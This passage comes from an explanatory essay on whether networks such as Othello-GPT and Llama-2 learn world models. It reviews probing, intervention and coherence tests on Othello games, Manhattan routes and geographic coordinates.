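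They then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions across whole layers, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting the same neurons to zero, or to their average, made its predictions much worse. So the trees preserve most of what the neurons contribute, even though they test only four conditions.

Removing only the neurons for a single line of discs lowered a move's probability by 0.057 on average when that line made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different line did. The abstract reports a roughly five- to tenfold difference, but this matches only the stricter counts of near-total drops in probability, and mainly for squares away from the centre. Illegal moves still rarely displaced legal ones from the top predictions.

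The best argument that a collection of local rules can be a world model starts from the rules of Othello. Across the 60 playable squares, there are 960 lines along which a move can be legal, counting every direction and every possible number of flanked discs. A program could check them all with a short loop, but it would still run one local check after another. A transformer layer has no loop and handles the squares in parallel, so a general rule has to appear in it as many local ones. A network that contained all 960 checks and accepted a move when any of them succeeded would apply the rules of Othello exactly. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each layer, which is enough to hold these checks.

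The rule-based neurons also support the claim that later layers use a board. A neuron can follow the rule "E2 is mine" only if its input already encodes who owns E2. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they gave the decision trees the board decoded from the network instead of the true board.

The argument against calling this a world model is that even a long list of rules may contain nothing general. Mitchell compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. A person who understands flanking can apply it to a line they have never seen used, or play on a ten-by-ten board, which memorising 960 patterns would not allow. Mitchell and her colleagues tried and failed to disprove Nanda and colleagues' results, so she accepts that the network's board representation is causal and relevant to its task, but she doubts that it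 is abstract or efficient.

"Efficient" can mean short to write down or easy to use. A collection of local rules is long to write down but may be easy to use, because a transformer can apply hundreds of them at once. Mitchell uses the second sense, explaining efficiency as not requiring much work from the agent. Local rules may therefore be efficient in her sense, so her stronger objection is that they lack abstraction.

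"Bag of heuristics" describes how the network computes the board better than it describes how the network uses the board to find legal moves. Checking that E2 is empty and that a suitable line runs from it applies part of Othello's rules exactly. The neuron for A4, which helps compute the board, is a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. For Yildirim and Paul, this need not matter, because a network can preserve structure without computing it neatly.

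Othello-GPT can't play on Mitchell's ten-by-ten board because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would leave out of training every game in which a player flips discs along one particular line, then check whether the network predicts that moves flipping discs along that line are legal. Li and colleagues left out all the games with one opening move, but every such line could still occur in the remaining games, so the network's success in that test doesn't show that it has a general rule.

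### Do different routes lead to the same game?

A network can predict legal moves nearly perfectly without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet over 99% of its predictions are legal because columns are rarely full.

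They therefore compare whole continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 in Othello, and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different states and looks for continuations that are valid from only one. For example, the openings E3 and F4 allow the same three replies, but F3 followed by G3 is legal only after E3. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows from only that state. Precision is the share of continuations the network allows from only one state that are in fact valid from only that state.

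Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on games from championships. They also trained new networks on routes through Manhattan, which they built from the start and end points of taxi rides. The last column of the table gives the share of games or routes that stayed valid when the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one about once in every ten steps:

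| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

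The network trained on random games, which is the Othello-GPT of the probing experiments, does very well on the compression test. The pairs of sequences in the test must come mostly from openings, because a thousand random games rarely share a board later on. (There are 8,200 possible sequences of six moves and about 55,000 of seven.) But the continuations run to the end of the game. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one sequence, and the pair counted as a failure if the network rejected even one of their moves after the other sequence. With around 50 moves in each continuation, a score of 0.98 means roughly one disagreement in 75,000 moves.

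This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT's predictions are coherent, but it reveals less about how the network produces them. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the domain, in their sense, if and only if its next-step predictions are exactly right, so an enormous look-up table would also pass. The later random-label experiments, in which new networks partly grouped boards by their legal moves, instead tested what a network can easily learn next. Keyon Vafa, the lead author of both studies, explains the distinction in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* by comparing Kepler with Newton. Their models predicted the motion of planets equally well, but Newton's laws also apply to much else.

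The championship network's compression score of zero is partly unfair. Strong players don't choose among legal moves at random, and the order in which they reached a position may give some clue to how they will continue. A perfect predictor of their games might therefore give different continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same board. The network's failure on detours is harder to excuse, because a network that applied the rules to the current board should cope with a bad move as well as a good one. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, only 66% of its games stayed legal.

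The Manhattan networks give the clearest reason not to infer a world model from decoding. Linear probes recovered the current intersection with 91 to 99% accuracy, and nearly every predicted turn was legal. Yet the networks trained on shortest routes failed almost completely after a few detours. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the random-walk network. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors did not explain the network's map.

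The random-walk network is still better than its score of 0.50 suggests. If each continuation has about 50 turns, one disagreement in about 2,000 turns would fail half the pairs. With 10% detours, all of the same network's routes were valid, and with 50% detours, 97% were, so a map with a few impossible streets can be good enough for most journeys. Coherence therefore comes in degrees, and anyone who says that a network has a world model should say which uses that model supports.

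### Seven networks that agree

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

They then tested whether different models represent the board in similar ways. They ran the same games through a pair of models, took the activations from the last layer, and learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. After alignment, the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the pair, the games and the method. They conclude that the models learned similar board features, and regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

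However, the alignment compares the models only with one another. Two networks' activations might be similar because both networks represent the board, or because both represent the latest move, the stage of the game, or the likely next moves. This second possibility is especially plausible at the last layer, since the network computes its predictions directly from it. The similarity may also be high regardless of the board if the activations in each network all point in roughly the same direction. Running the comparison on untrained networks, or on activations from mismatched games, would show how much of the similarity is trivial.

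The aligned networks had also seen only 20,000 games each. At that stage, the six models in the comparison still predicted illegal moves on 27 to 38% of synthetic positions. High similarity between them can't show that they had learned a correct board, because their play suggests that they had not. Knowing which activations came from the same position should also make alignment easier, but Bart and Mistral oddly scored only 0.79 on synthetic games when the method was given this information, and 0.97 when it was not.

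The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", the ability of a model trained on moves to identify the right positions on a board. Similarity between two models doesn't measure this ability. More relevant evidence comes from a few example positions, where the square whose vector was closest to the predicted move's was next to that move on the board. Lee and colleagues' factored probe gives better evidence of the same kind, because their comparison included a control.

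Yuan and Søgaard also had the models predict two moves in a row. For models trained on all the synthetic games, the error rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8 and 6.2%. The increase probably comes from how the models had to produce the moves rather than from an inability to run the game forward. A model that takes its own first move as input and predicts again should do about as well on the second move as on the first, and in Vafa and colleagues' tests the synthetic-game network completed whole games legally.

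### A map and its user

Mitchell classifies the place-name findings as a "map", one of the levels on Andreas's scale. She adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that it is unclear what would read it inside a brain or a machine. In Llama-2, the later layers would have to do this.

Coordinates are a good candidate for part of a world model because they imply so many relations between places. The 39,585 places on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list form about 783 million pairs. A model that stored two coordinates for each place could work out the distance between any pair, and which of the two lies further north, without storing either fact. But decoding coordinates from a model shows only that a researcher could work out these relations, not that the model does.

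Distance also takes some computation. Attention heads compare activations by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results, an operation called a dot product. If a network stored each place as an arrow of length one from the centre of the Earth, the dot product of two arrows, $u$ and $v$, would give the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$u \cdot v = \cos\theta$$

The distance between two places along the Earth's surface is the angle between them at the Earth's center, in radians, multiplied by the Earth's radius. Computing that distance from latitude and longitude would take several more steps. So even if a linear probe can read coordinates from a network, the network might not represent them in a form its attention heads could easily use.

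Gurnee and Tegmark provide some evidence that the order of places is easier to recover than their exact positions. They trained probes on only the few components along which the activations varied most. As they added components, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions, rose much faster than R². They conclude that the model represents space and time explicitly, but in its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into ours. A coarse sorting by region and period could also produce a good order before accurate values.

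The condition on rules for change needs adapting, because towns don't move. The natural equivalent for places is travel, so a model that represents Lyon's location should be able to work out what lies 100 km to the north. For dates, the equivalent is adding and comparing intervals, as in working out someone's age at death. A set of coordinates doesn't include a procedure for doing either.

A single coherent timeline should put songs, films and books on the same scale. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one of these types out of the probe's training data, the proximity error for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.159 to 0.271, where chance is 0.5. The order within the omitted type remained largely correct, so they attribute the errors to a shift in the predicted dates. Such a shift would preserve the order of two films but could reverse the order of a film and a song. The failures on held-out continents and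 the separate directions for "north" within and across countries raise similar doubts about a single map of places.

Yildirim and Paul give an example of incoherence in a language model. In 2023, they asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. A model of how objects balance should not depend on the word used for a ball. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models mostly have "instrumental knowledge", which they define as an ability to perform tasks. This knowledge may include only part of a world model.

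They also doubt that results from Othello will carry over to language models. The training games cover a small domain densely, and each playable square has its own token. Text covers the world far less evenly, and it has no fixed set of tokens for positions on the Earth. A full world model might also require more computation than the improvement in next-word prediction would justify.

Vafa and colleagues tested the coherence of language models with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When the clues fixed every seat, Llama-2-70B solved 77% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved all of them. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, the models often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Llama-2-70B passed this compression test in 8% of cases and GPT-4 in 21%. A model can therefore do well on puzzles with one solution and still treat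 equivalent descriptions inconsistently. Both models are older, and because the puzzles involve no geography, the results don't show whether Llama-2's map is coherent.

Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Chen and colleagues tested whether language models compute distances, routes or orderings from the coordinates that probes recover. Correct answers about distance would not show that a model does this, since many texts give the distance between well-known cities.

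A better experiment would edit one place and ask about many others. Suppose an experimenter moves Lyon's decoded position a distance $\delta$ to the north. For a distant place at an angle $\theta$ from north, as seen from Lyon, the distance should change by about

$$\Delta d \approx -\delta \cos\theta$$

If Lyon's decoded position is shifted 100 km north, a place due north should become 100 km closer, a place to the north-east about 71 km closer, and a place due south 100 km further away, while the distance to a place due east should hardly change. The model need not give exact figures, as long as its judgements about which of two places is nearer to Lyon change in this pattern. That would show that later layers use the decoded position to calculate distances.
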